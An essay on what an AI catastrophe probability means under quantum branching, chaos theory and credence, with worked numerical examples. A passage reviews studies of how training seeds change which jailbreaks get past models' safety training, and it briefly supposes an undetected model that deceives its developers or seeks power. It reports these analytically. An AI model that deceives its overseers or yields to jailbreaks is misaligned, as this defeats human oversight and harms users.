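Extending the deadline T raises the probability of doom in a branching universe, because every history in which AI has killed everyone by 2036 is also one in which it has done so by 2046. *Making Sense of P(doom)* wrongly lists this view as a common error, on the grounds that the branching structure is fixed from the start. The whole tree of branches may well be fixed, since the Schrödinger equation is deterministic, but B(T) is the weight of a part of that tree, and a later T selects a larger part.

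The share of branches that end in catastrophe can be fixed for each date and still be larger for later dates. Suppose the share by 2036 is 0.10, and AI kills everyone in a tenth of the remaining branches, by weight, during the following decade. The share by 2046 is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. It could stay at 0.10 only if none of the remaining weight led to catastrophe in those ten years.

Axio's other statements agree with this. The same piece describes the probability of doom by time t as rising with t towards a limit below certainty. The study notes define a "branchcone" as the set of timelines that extend forward from a given moment for a stated duration, so a longer duration gives a different set. Perhaps the point was that the probability of doom with no deadline doesn't grow just because someone considers a longer period. That would be true, but doom with no deadline is a different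 event from doom by time t.

### Whether the weights are chances

In the many-worlds interpretation, both results of the electron measurement happen, so it is puzzling that one of them has a probability of 0.36. Philosophers who accept the interpretation agree that the branches have weights but disagree about whether those weights are chances.

Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, argues that branch weights are chances because they fill the roles that chance fills. We learn about chances from statistics, match our credences to the chances we know, and are uncertain about chancy events before they happen. Saunders argues that all of this holds for branch weights and concludes that branching structures "just are" chances. Physicists similarly identified heat with the motion of particles after finding that the motion did everything heat was supposed to do.

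His account also explains why nobody can measure a single chance directly. An electron with an amplitude of 0.60 for up is in almost the same state as one with 0.61. The Schrödinger equation preserves the overlap between two states, so no device can reliably give clearly different readings for such similar electrons. Only repeated trials reveal the weights, and they do so only in branches that together hold most of the weight. Since the decade to 2036 happens once in our branch, no instrument could measure the branch share of catastrophe, even in principle.

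Uncertainty is harder to explain, because someone who knows that both results will happen seems to have nothing left to wonder about. *The Everett Interpretation* (Saunders, 2021) offers several answers. One is that people belong to whole histories and don't know which history is theirs. Another is that an observer who keeps her eyes closed during the measurement becomes two observers, neither of whom knows the result yet. This second answer fits AI catastrophe quite well. The events that set a branch on course for catastrophe could happen years before anyone died, and until then people in both kinds of branch would not know which kind they were in.

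Other supporters of many-worlds think the interpretation eliminates chance. Everett titled one manuscript "Wave Mechanics Without Probability". In *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath accept that the weights are objective features of the quantum state but argue that calling them objective probabilities is "a mere façon de parler", a manner of speaking. They compare weights to banknotes, which are physical objects but are money only because people treat them as money. In their view, a weight likewise becomes a probability only because of how rational people use it.

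This disagreement matters less for p(doom) than it seems, because both views provide a number for an estimate to match. If the branch share is 0.1, Saunders would say that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Brown and Ben Porath would say that the world contains a quantity equal to 0.1, and that a rational person who knew it would have a credence of 10% in catastrophe.

### An argument from rational choice

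The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational people in a branching world must use the weights as probabilities, and Wallace later developed the argument. It starts with someone who knows the quantum state and can bet on measurement results. A bet gives a prize to her future selves in some branches. The argument assumes only that her preferences follow rules of consistency and depend on the physical situation, not on how she describes it, and it assumes nothing about probability.

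Suppose first that up and down have equal amplitudes. Either bet leads to one branch with the prize and one without. The bets differ only in whether the winning branch is labelled up or down, and she doesn't care about labels. She should therefore value the bets equally, as she would if each result had a probability of one half.

For the electron with weights of 0.36 and 0.64, further quantum measurements that don't affect the prize can divide the up branch into 9 equal parts and the down branch into 16, each with a weight of 0.04. Because the 25 parts have equal amplitudes, the same symmetry applies, and she should value a bet on up as if it had a probability of 9/25, or 0.36. The symmetry holds only when the parts have equal weights, so this isn't ordinary branch counting.

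The argument works only if she regards the extra measurements as irrelevant. Wallace calls this premise branching indifference. It says that splitting a branch doesn't change its value if the new branches differ only in ways she doesn't care about. Saunders notes that critics have thought this premise "particularly vulnerable". Someone who wanted as many of her future selves as possible to receive the prize would reject it, since dividing a branch would seem to create more winners. Wallace can reply that branches have no definite number, so this goal makes no sense.

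In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) argues that such a reply isn't enough. He imagines people who know that they live in a simulation and that each press of a red button replaces their universe with several successors, though they can't find out how many. The simulators have written an inconspicuous number into each successor, and these numbers add up consistently however many successors there are. The inhabitants can use the numbers to rank bets, and may have no other workable rule, but the numbers have no significance. By the same reasoning, the failure of branch counting doesn't show that quantum weights should guide anyone.

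Kent also describes one person who cares mainly about her best-off future self, another who cares mainly about her worst-off, and a third who would hold a vote among all her future selves. Their choices violate the axioms that defenders of many-worlds propose, but he considers each of them coherent. Planning only for the best possible outcome would be odd in a single world, where that outcome may never happen, but in a branching world the best-off future self will exist.

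Kent's objection extends to the evidence for the weights. In another imagined multiverse, each press of the button creates one successor with a 0 on a tape and one with a 1, and no weights exist. After many presses, people whose tapes show 75% zeros conclude that zeros have a weight of 0.75, while people whose tapes show 30% zeros conclude that the weight is 0.30. Both groups wrongly decide that branches like their own are the important ones. He concludes that no known version of many-worlds explains why we should expect the statistics that physicists observe.

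Saunders replies that chance in a single world has a similar problem. If the universe is large enough, misleading runs of results happen somewhere in it, and the people who see them are unlucky. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, likewise argue that Kent's worries also apply to single-world interpretations. Kent's own alternative drops fundamental probability and treats the results of quantum experiments as a long string of data with no significantly shorter description. That may be enough for physics, but it gives no probability to a single event such as extinction, because one outcome is too short a record to compress.

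Quantum weights differ from arbitrary numbers in a simulation because the amplitudes behind them determine where photons arrive. Kent is still right that this role in interference doesn't by itself make the weights a guide to what we should expect. The best reason to use them is simply that the results of quantum experiments give us grounds to adopt the Born rule. Brown and Ben Porath discuss critics who consider the Deutsch-Wallace argument redundant for this reason. People who reject many-worlds can also adopt the rule on this basis.

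### The same number without many worlds

Collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions of large objects break down at random and leave a single outcome, with probabilities very close to the branch weights. A branch share of 0.1 then becomes an ordinary chance of about 10%, and only one history happens.

The pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm also has a single history, but no randomness. Particles always have exact positions, and the quantum wave determines how they move. The wave still divides into branches, and the particles end up in one of them. Nobody knows the exact positions, but the standard assumption is that they follow the Born rule, which weights each possible arrangement by the wave's squared amplitude. If this holds at one time, the equations ensure that it holds later. A share of 0.1 means that the possible present arrangements that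 lead to catastrophe have a tenth of the total weight.

In pilot-wave theory, the probability of catastrophe is a rerun fraction. M is the set of particle arrangements compatible with the present quantum state, and μ comes from the squared amplitude. Many different distributions of spin speeds gave the same odds for the wheel of fortune, whereas pilot-wave theory specifies one particular distribution of particle arrangements. Saunders points out, however, that what chances are in pilot-wave theory remains an open question.

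| Theory | Which histories happen | What a share of 0.1 is | What exact reruns would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-worlds | All of them | A tenth of the total branch weight | Produce the same branches with the same weights |
| Collapse | One, at random | A chance of about 10% | End in catastrophe about a tenth of the time |
| Pilot-wave | One, fixed by the particles' positions | A tenth of the possible positions, by squared amplitude | Always end the same way |

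Some interpretations, such as QBism, don't fit this pattern. In QBism, the quantum state expresses a person's own beliefs about what they will experience, so a share calculated from it would be another credence. But anyone who thinks the quantum state describes something real can give p(doom) much the same meaning as Axio does, without accepting the many-worlds claim that the other histories happen too.

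### Which quantum state

Quantum physics solves one problem with the rerun reading, which is that under deterministic classical laws only an incomplete description of the present could give a probability between 0 and 1. In the many-worlds and collapse theories, a complete quantum description can give a value such as 0.1 without anyone choosing a reference class or a starting distribution. In the pilot-wave theory, a complete description would include the particles' positions, so the value would again be 0 or 1. But under the usual assumption, nobody could learn those positions precisely enough to predict outcomes better than the Born rule does.

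But the weights only give a number once the quantum state is specified, and our evidence fits a vast range of states. These can differ in ways that matter, such as the contents of a company's servers. Suppose the states that fit the evidence form two groups, one with a branch share of 2% and the other with 18%. Someone who finds the groups equally credible will arrive at 10%, and someone who gives the first group a credence of 3/4 will arrive at 6%. The actual branch share is either 2% or 18%, so neither person's figure equals it.

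The Deutsch-Wallace argument doesn't help here, because it assumes someone who knows the quantum state. Brown and Ben Porath quote Wallace's remark that his theorem is "silent on what to do when the quantum state is not known". Wallace later developed a broader theory that also covers this kind of ignorance, but it relies on people's credences about which state is actual.

A defender of the branch reading could try to use the weights to decide this too. Aaronson notes that evolving a quantum state for the early universe forward to today gives other branches besides ours. We could take all the branches that fit a description of today's world and calculate what share of their weight goes to futures that end in catastrophe. But we would need to know the state of the early universe, and the result, like the rerun fraction, would depend on how much the description includes.

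Even for a single known state, the Born rule can give a share close to 0 or 1. This happens if nearly all the branches that grow out of the present lead to the same outcome, however many branches there are. The share can be intermediate only if quantum events between now and 2036 determine whether a catastrophe happens.

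## How quickly small random events change history

Quantum events can determine whether AI kills everyone by September 2036 only if their effects grow from the scale of molecules to the scale of human affairs within ten years. The same applies to reruns that differ only in how air molecules are moving.

### From molecules to billiard balls

Everyday randomness may start as quantum randomness. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that this is true of every physical process to which people successfully apply probabilities, but not of a scientist's uncertainty about which theory is correct.

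Their main calculation concerns a gas of identical balls of radius r and mass m, which travel an average distance l between collisions at an average speed v. Quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum. When two balls approach each other, this leaves some uncertainty in their sideways offset, which determines the angle at which they bounce apart. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that uncertainty as

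Δb = √2 × (a + ħl / (2amv))

where a is the initial uncertainty in each ball's sideways position and ħ is the constant that sets the size of quantum effects. Reducing a shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, because a precisely located ball has a very uncertain sideways speed and drifts on its way to the collision. They choose the value of a that makes Δb as small as possible, which gives 2√(ħl/(mv)). For a 160-gram billiard ball that travels one metre at one metre per second, this minimum is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton.

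Each collision then amplifies the uncertainty. If two balls touch at a slightly different point, they leave at a slightly different angle, and the error widens as they travel. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that every collision multiplies it by 1 + 2l/r, which is about 70 for billiard balls. The uncertainty is still only 0.4 millimetres after seven collisions, but after eight it is 2.9 centimetres, the radius of the ball. Quantum mechanics then leaves open which ball it will hit next. The number of collisions needed to reach this point is

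n = log(r/Δb) / log(1 + 2l/r)

| System | Initial uncertainty, in radii | Growth per collision | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 18 | × 4,250 | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.43 | × 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Billiard balls | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | × 70 | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | × 5 | 25 |

A result below 1 means the formula breaks down because quantum uncertainty dominates from the start. In air, the uncertainty before the first collision is 18 times the molecule's radius.

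All four rows are rough estimates, because water molecules are not hard balls that fly freely between collisions, real billiard balls slow down, and drivers steer bumper cars. The rows for air and water matter most for history, and these simplifications affect them least. If the initial uncertainty in water were ten times smaller, the formula would still give only about two collisions, and a molecule of air collides about a billion times a second. Branches that separate now therefore differ at the molecular level almost immediately.

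### A coin toss

Albrecht and Phillips then try to trace the result of a coin toss back to molecules. The timing of the nerve signal that triggers the toss is uncertain by about a millisecond, a figure they take from neuroscience. One proposed cause is the random opening and closing of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms in and out of nerve cells. Water molecules jostle these channels, so if the randomness in the water is quantum, the randomness in the signal's timing is too.

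They assume that the hand moves upwards at 5 metres per second and that the flick adds another 5. A one-millisecond error in the release then changes the time in the air by 1 × 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5 milliseconds. The catch adds an independent error of the same size, which brings the total to √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 milliseconds. A coin one centimetre wide would spin at 4 × 5/(π × 0.01), or about 640 turns a second, so the timing error amounts to roughly half a turn, enough to change heads to tails.

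The assumed speeds and coin size favour the conclusion. At the assumed 10 metres per second, a coin rises about five metres. If the hand and the flick each contribute 1.5 metres per second, it rises about half a metre, and for a coin 2.4 centimetres wide the same formulas give a timing error of only 0.06 of a turn. An error that small would change the result only if the coin was already close to landing the other way up. Nerve noise could also affect the strength and angle of the flick, which the calculation leaves out. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they neglect significant factors and offer only a plausibility argument, which makes quantum coin tosses believable but doesn't show that ordinary tosses are quantum.

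### The limit of weather prediction

The weather is a better-studied route from molecules to human affairs. People use "the butterfly effect" for two different claims about it.

In ordinary chaos, a small error δ₀ grows exponentially, to δ₀e^(λt) after time t. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives a doubling time of about two to three days for errors in atmospheric models. At 2.5 days per doubling, making the initial error ten times smaller keeps a forecast useful for about eight more days, and making it a million times smaller adds about 50. Exponential growth therefore sets no fixed limit on prediction, because a better measurement always extends the forecast.

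In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that, in a fluid that moves on many scales at once, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes, and an error in eddies of one size spreads to the next size up in roughly the time those eddies take to turn over. Smaller eddies turn over faster, with each halving of width reducing the turnover time to about 0.63 of its previous value.

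Suppose the largest eddies take one unit of time to turn over. An error that starts in the fifth-largest size needs about 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 2.4 units to spread through the largest. An error that starts in the tenth-largest size needs 2.68 units, and one that starts in infinitely small eddies needs only 2.70, so starting with a smaller error adds almost no time. Real eddies have a minimum size, because viscosity smooths out anything smaller, and below that size errors grow exponentially. But in strongly turbulent air this growth is so fast that it barely delays the error's spread to the largest eddies.

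Valadão and colleagues also studied thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules. They simulated pairs of flows with the same starting velocities but different noise, and concluded that the noise affects the largest scales after about one turnover time of the largest eddies. Their simplified model represents each scale by a single velocity and has no spatial layout, so it can't give this time in days. They also found that viscosity at first weakens a very small local disturbance, sometimes until it is lost in the thermal noise, so molecules may do more to change the weather than a real butterfly does.

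*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews earlier work, including "perfect twin" experiments, in which researchers run the same detailed weather model from slightly different starting conditions. The differences between runs stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim's results seem to extend the limit of weather prediction past 30 days. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the weather already on record. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 33 days. The model can therefore follow the real weather for a month from the right starting conditions, but this doesn't mean that two nearly identical atmospheres would stay alike for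 that long.

There is also reason to distrust AI models on this question. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models but much more slowly in AI models. They attribute the difference to training data that omit small and fast motions. When they ran another AI model, Pangu-Weather, in steps of one hour instead of 24, tiny errors grew much faster, and the length of its useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

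The twin experiments therefore suggest that the weather in two branches would be unrelated after about three weeks. Even if Lorenz was wrong and only exponential growth applies, an initial difference 10²⁰ times smaller than the differences we notice in the weather would become noticeable after about 66 doublings, or just five and a half months at 2.5 days each.

David Deutsch objects that quantum systems do not amplify errors in this way. Palmer quotes him in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* as saying that small deviations from an initial quantum state "tend to cause only small deviations from the predicted final state". This is true of the quantum state as a whole, but a single quantum state can contain many branches with different weather. Deutsch's point also implies that a slight change to the present quantum state changes the branch share only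 slightly, even though the weather within each branch is chaotic.

### Who is born

The weather affects when people travel, whom they meet and when they go to bed. Small changes in timing can change which child a couple conceives, because tens or hundreds of millions of sperm compete to reach one egg. Each sperm carries one chromosome from each of the father's 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations. Recombination, in which paired chromosomes swap segments, makes nearly every sperm genetically unique.

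Even without a change in the weather, sperm swim through fluid whose molecules move differently in different branches. The body takes about two and a half months to make a sperm cell, so after that the sperm themselves would also carry different mixtures of genes. Almost every child conceived more than a few weeks after the start of a rerun would be genetically different from the one conceived in our history, and many couples would conceive at another time or not at all.

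Random changes in who is conceived affect history too slowly to matter much by 2036. A child conceived in January 2027 will be eight years old in September 2036, so nobody whose existence depends on events after today will be running an AI laboratory by then. These changes matter a great deal by 2100, because most people alive then will have been conceived after 2026. They also matter for reruns that start in the past. Geoffrey Hinton was born in 1947 and Dario Amodei in 1983, so a rerun from 1980 would contain Hinton but almost certainly not Amodei, and a rerun from 1940 would almost certainly contain neither.

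Over ten years, small events change history mainly by affecting people who are already alive. A fatal car crash can depend on a fraction of a second, so within weeks the people who die on the roads would differ from one rerun to another. A leading researcher or a head of government might die early in one rerun and live to old age in another.

### Different people, similar outcomes

Large outcomes can stay the same even when nearly all the individuals change. About 130 million children are born each year, about 51% of them boys. If the sex of each child is independent of the others, the share of boys in a given year would typically vary between reruns by only about 0.004 percentage points, even if every child were different. Random differences mostly cancel out when an outcome is the sum of many small, independent contributions.

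Small random events don't cancel out when a result is close and the outcome depends on which side of a threshold it falls. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A rainstorm in the right county could have reversed that result, but not a lead of a million votes.

The same comparison between the lead and the noise shows when the fraction of reruns ending in catastrophe can be intermediate. Suppose catastrophe happens if the world's precautions against dangerous AI fall short of what survival requires. Random events make the surplus or shortfall vary between reruns, following a bell curve with standard deviation s.

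| Average surplus of precautions | Reruns that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3s | 0.1% |
| 1.28s | 10% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −3s (a shortfall) | 99.9% |

If catastrophe occurs in 10% of reruns or branches, the average surplus is only slightly larger than the typical effect of random events. With a much larger surplus, the fraction is close to 0, and with a large shortfall, it is close to 1. Random events have more time to accumulate before a later deadline, so the fraction for 2036 could be close to 0 or 1 even if the fraction for 2100 is not.

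It is hard to know how large s is for AI. Several companies are building similar systems with similar methods, so if an accident delayed one, another would probably build powerful AI soon afterwards. This makes the arrival of powerful AI less sensitive to chance. But a few company heads and government officials can make decisions that affect the whole field, and chance differences in those decisions don't average out.

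### Repeated training runs

Researchers can rerun the training of an AI model, though they can't rerun the decade. Training usually starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to such details of its training.

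Very small changes can separate two training runs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a partly trained network, altered one slightly and trained both identically. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Training therefore seems to be much more sensitive to small disturbances early on. The gap between the copies did not grow exponentially. The experiment did not measure safety.

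The most extensive evidence on safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that words a harmful request to get around a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues took billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 mixtures of data, with three random seeds for each mixture, and gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often the models failed to refuse each prompt.

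Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models trained on the same data from different pretraining seeds. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. The particular run therefore affected which prompts got through much more than the data did.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The new models had a correlation of only 0.844 with the original and with each other, much closer to the correlation for different seeds than to that for a shared run. Runs with the same seed can still differ because graphics chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. If large companies' training runs behave similarly, two branches that separate shortly before a run would produce models with different weaknesses. New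 models appear every few months, so this divergence happens far faster than one generation of people replaces another.

As with births, the total changed much less than the details. A model's overall failure rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for its data mixture. The average across all models was 53% based on an automated judge's labels and about 28% after an audit of those labels. The data explained 49% of the variation between models in the overall rate, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%.

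Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned (further trained) two models on each of two harmless datasets, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models substantially more willing to comply, and the seed affected only the size of the increase. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

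*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a wider spread across five models with five seeds each. With one training method, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.0. This spread mixes differences between models and between seeds, so we can't tell how much of it would appear from retraining a single model with different seeds.

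These effects may be smaller in the largest models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five small model sizes, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Neither study included models trained to refuse harmful requests, and the models Chang and colleagues tested are tiny by current standards.

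We can learn little about whole histories from repeated training runs. The runs hold fixed the data, the code and the developers' aims, all of which could change over a decade. They measure refusals, not whether a very capable system would try to seize power. Developers can also test a model and discard it if it turns out badly, which would remove some of the differences between reruns. But a company may train its leading model once and then run a huge number of copies, so a flaw that arises by chance in that run, unlike most accidents, appears in every copy and does not average out.

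If chance in training determines whether a powerful system turns against people, as it determines which jailbreaks work on a small model, the fraction of histories that end in catastrophe could be well between 0 and 1 even by 2036. But dangerous behaviour could instead be like the effect that Fraser and colleagues found, which appeared with every seed. In that case, nearly all reruns could end the same way, even though their models, weather and road deaths would differ.

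## Unknown facts that are the same in every rerun

Nobody knows whether the methods that companies will use to train far more capable AI systems will produce a dangerous system with almost every random seed. If they will, that fact is the same in every rerun from today and in every quantum branch that starts from the present.

A fixed unknown is a fact that nobody knows but that is the same in every rerun. A person's credence in catastrophe has to allow for each possibility about that fact. Only the true one affects the rerun fraction and the branch share, even if nobody ever finds out which it is.

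### What stays the same

Mathematical facts are the clearest examples. The answer to a long calculation that nobody has done yet doesn't depend on the weather, an election or the spin of an electron, so it would be the same even in reruns that started in 1900. The laws of nature also stay the same, including any that physicists haven't discovered.

An unknown fact about the present is the same in every rerun or branch only if they start late enough. Suppose a company has trained a model that deceives its developers, and nobody has noticed. Every branch from today begins with that model on the company's servers. So does every rerun from today, if the starting description M includes the contents of computer memories. But reruns from 2020 might never contain the model.

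Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Its difficulty is only partly fixed, though people often talk about it as one fixed fact. For a given design, training method and set of data, a fixed number of the possible seeds would produce a system that tries to seize power. The design and method companies choose, and how long they test the result, could differ between reruns.

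For example, suppose companies adopt method X in 70% of reruns and method Y in the other 30%. Each method either always keeps a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) under control or never does. The rerun fraction then depends on which methods work:

| Methods that work | Reruns that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both | 0% |
| Only X | 30% |
| Only Y | 70% |
| Neither | 100% |

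Someone who gives each method an even chance of working, independently of the other, has a credence of 1/4 in each row. Their credence in catastrophe is (0 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. But the rerun fraction cannot be 0.5, because none of the four possibilities gives that value.

A defender of the rerun reading could let the unknown facts vary too, so that method X works in some reruns and fails in others. The fraction would then equal the credence, but only because somebody had weighted the reruns by how likely each answer seemed, so it would just represent that person's beliefs. For mathematical facts, reruns with different answers would be impossible, since π has the same digits in every possible world.

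### From chance to credence

In 1980 David Lewis proposed a rule that connects credence with chance, which he called the Principal Principle. If you know that the chance of an event A is x, your credence in A should also be x:

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

E is the rest of your evidence, which must be "admissible", meaning that it gives you information about A only by giving you information about A's chance. The results of a coin's earlier tosses are admissible evidence about the next toss. A reliable message from the future that the coin will land heads is inadmissible, and anyone who received one should ignore the chance and bet on heads.

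People who don't know the chance should average the possible values, weighting each by their credence in it. This average is the expected chance:

Cr(A) = Σ Cr(the chance of A is xᵢ) × xᵢ

The same rule works for branch shares if knowing the share should set a person's credence. Brown and Ben Porath accept that it should, even though they deny that branch weights are chances. For rerun fractions, M must also include everything relevant that the person knows.

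A thought experiment in *Quantum immortality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines a fixed unknown with quantum chance. Before going to sleep, a person who doesn't know the tenth digit of π guesses it. Quantum events then determine how seven tossed coins land. The sleeper survives if the guess was right or all seven coins land heads, and otherwise dies.

If the guess was right, the sleeper survives in every branch. If it was wrong, the sleeper survives only in the 1/128 of the branches, by weight, where all the coins land heads. With a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, the credence in survival should be

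0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/128 ≈ 0.107

But the share of branches with a survivor is either 1 or about 0.008, and anyone can find out which by looking up the digit. A friend who finds the sleeper alive in the morning should be about 93% confident that the guess was right, since 0.1 / 0.107 ≈ 0.93.

### Two ways to be at 50%

Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a 50% probability of AI catastrophe. Ana knows that exactly half of all reruns end in catastrophe, perhaps because the outcome depends on a treaty vote with even odds. Ben thinks that catastrophe happens in 98% of reruns if alignment is hard and in 2% if it is easy, and he considers the hard and easy cases equally likely. His probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5.

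Now suppose they could watch one independent rerun, with the same fixed facts as our world but with its other details drawn afresh, and it ended in catastrophe. Ana learns nothing about our world, because she already knew the fraction, so she stays at 0.5. Ben has learned something about alignment. By Bayes' theorem, his credence that it is hard rises to

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.98

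and his credence in catastrophe in our own world rises to 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.96.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe before any rerun | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one rerun ends in catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| After one ends in catastrophe and one in survival | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence beforehand that ten reruns would all end the same way | 0.002 | 0.82 |

More generally, if someone's credence in catastrophe is c and their uncertainty about the rerun fraction has variance v, then seeing one rerun end in catastrophe should change their credence to c + v/c. Ana's variance is zero, so her credence should stay the same. Ben's is 0.48² = 0.2304, so his credence should rise to 0.5 + 0.2304/0.5 ≈ 0.96.

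The formula gives a way to ask forecasters what they mean by a probability such as 10%. If they know that 10% of reruns end in catastrophe, then seeing one catastrophe should leave their credence that another rerun ends the same way at 10%. If they think the fraction is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, that credence should rise to 16.4%. If their doubt is entirely about fixed unknowns, so that either every rerun ends in catastrophe or none does, it should rise to 100%.

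Ana and Ben would both consider even odds fair for any single bet on what happens in our own world. The actual outcome couldn't show which of them had described the situation better, since both gave it the same probability.

Ana believes that half of all reruns end in survival, while Ben is certain that this is false, whether alignment is hard or easy. If a new result made Ben 90% confident that alignment was hard, his credence in catastrophe would rise to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88. The same result wouldn't affect Ana's credence, because she already knows what fraction of reruns end in catastrophe at alignment's actual level of difficulty.

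Real forecasters are probably much more like Ben, since nobody knows the rerun fraction. When they disagree about how very capable AI systems would behave, they are largely disagreeing about unknown facts that are the same in every rerun.

### The argument about "worlds"

In the LessWrong thread on the "informal multi-world model", several people explained that users of the site usually use "worlds" to mean possibilities that fit their information. One described imagining that an unknown computer program generated our world. Each program that might have done so counts as a possible world and gets a credence, which changes as evidence comes in. Another noted that logicians talked about possible worlds before the many-worlds interpretation existed.

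Other participants confused these possibilities with quantum branches. One argued that even a 99% risk of annihilation would leave "a guaranteed 1% of worlds with survivors". That would follow if the 99% were a share of branches, but the participant was discussing the estimates of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will kill everyone. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's probabilities are degrees of belief.

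Someone might be 99% confident that alignment is too hard to solve in time and 1% confident that it is easy. If it is too hard, nearly all branches end in extinction, and if it is easy, humanity survives in nearly all of them. This person's credence in extinction is about 99%, but they are also 99% confident that the branches where humanity survives have almost no total weight.

The commenter who had told people to stop using "worlds" this way replied similarly that it was a mistake to treat all uncertainty as uncertainty about which branch we will end up in, because some of it is about how deterministic processes already under way will turn out. There might be survivors in every branch, in none, or only in some, and we don't know which.

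The same commenter gave the example of a computer that runs a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63, but returns 62 because of a bug in the program. The world divides into a huge number of branches during those ten minutes, and the computer returns 62 in all of them, because the programmer made the mistake before the calculation began. A user who suspects a bug might be only 50% confident of getting the right answer, but this doesn't mean the computer gets it right in half the branches.

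The other person in that exchange objected that "all of them" is too strong. Suppose a cosmic ray has a probability of 10⁻¹² of flipping a particular bit of memory, and a wrong answer requires 200 independent flips because the computer corrects smaller errors. The probability of failure is then (10⁻¹²)²⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If the world's computers perform 10²² operations a second, such a failure would happen about once every 10²³⁷⁰ years, but it still happens in some branches.

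This person considered it "overwhelmingly likely" that humanity survives AI in at least some branches, because the Earth is far more chaotic than an error-correcting computer. But they thought that uncertainty about which model of the world is correct matters more than quantum uncertainty. They added that surviving branches could exist without accounting for most of the hope that things will go well.

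These positions are compatible. Some branches with survivors almost certainly exist, but their total weight could be anything from nearly 1 to around 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, and only the weight affects the branch share. The surviving weight could be substantial if survival depends on something like ordinary changes in the weather, but if it takes a freakish series of cosmic-ray accidents, the branch share of catastrophe is 1 for all practical purposes. The objector left open which of these is the case.

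A participant in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, imagines a very unlikely rescue from extinction. The first few researchers to work out how to build human-level AI die of aneurysms, one after another, until the world notices and sets up a government to ban the research. The participant doubts that this is the rescue that needs the least quantum luck, but the example shows how strange the surviving branches could be if nearly all the weight led to extinction.

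The commenter with the faulty program eventually stated the claim more carefully, saying that a process already under way might kill or save humanity in "essentially all" branches. The exceptions could be so rare that we would be more likely to be wrong about quantum physics than to end up in one.

### Betting on the digits of π

Albrecht and Phillips's theory seems to conflict with the distinction between credence and branch share. If every probability that works in practice comes from quantum physics, a useful credence in catastrophe should be an estimate of a quantum probability. They accept that a single counterexample would refute their theory, and they discuss one suggested by the physicist Sean Carroll, a bet on the millionth digit of π. People who don't know the digit can sensibly give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, although the digit is the same in every branch.

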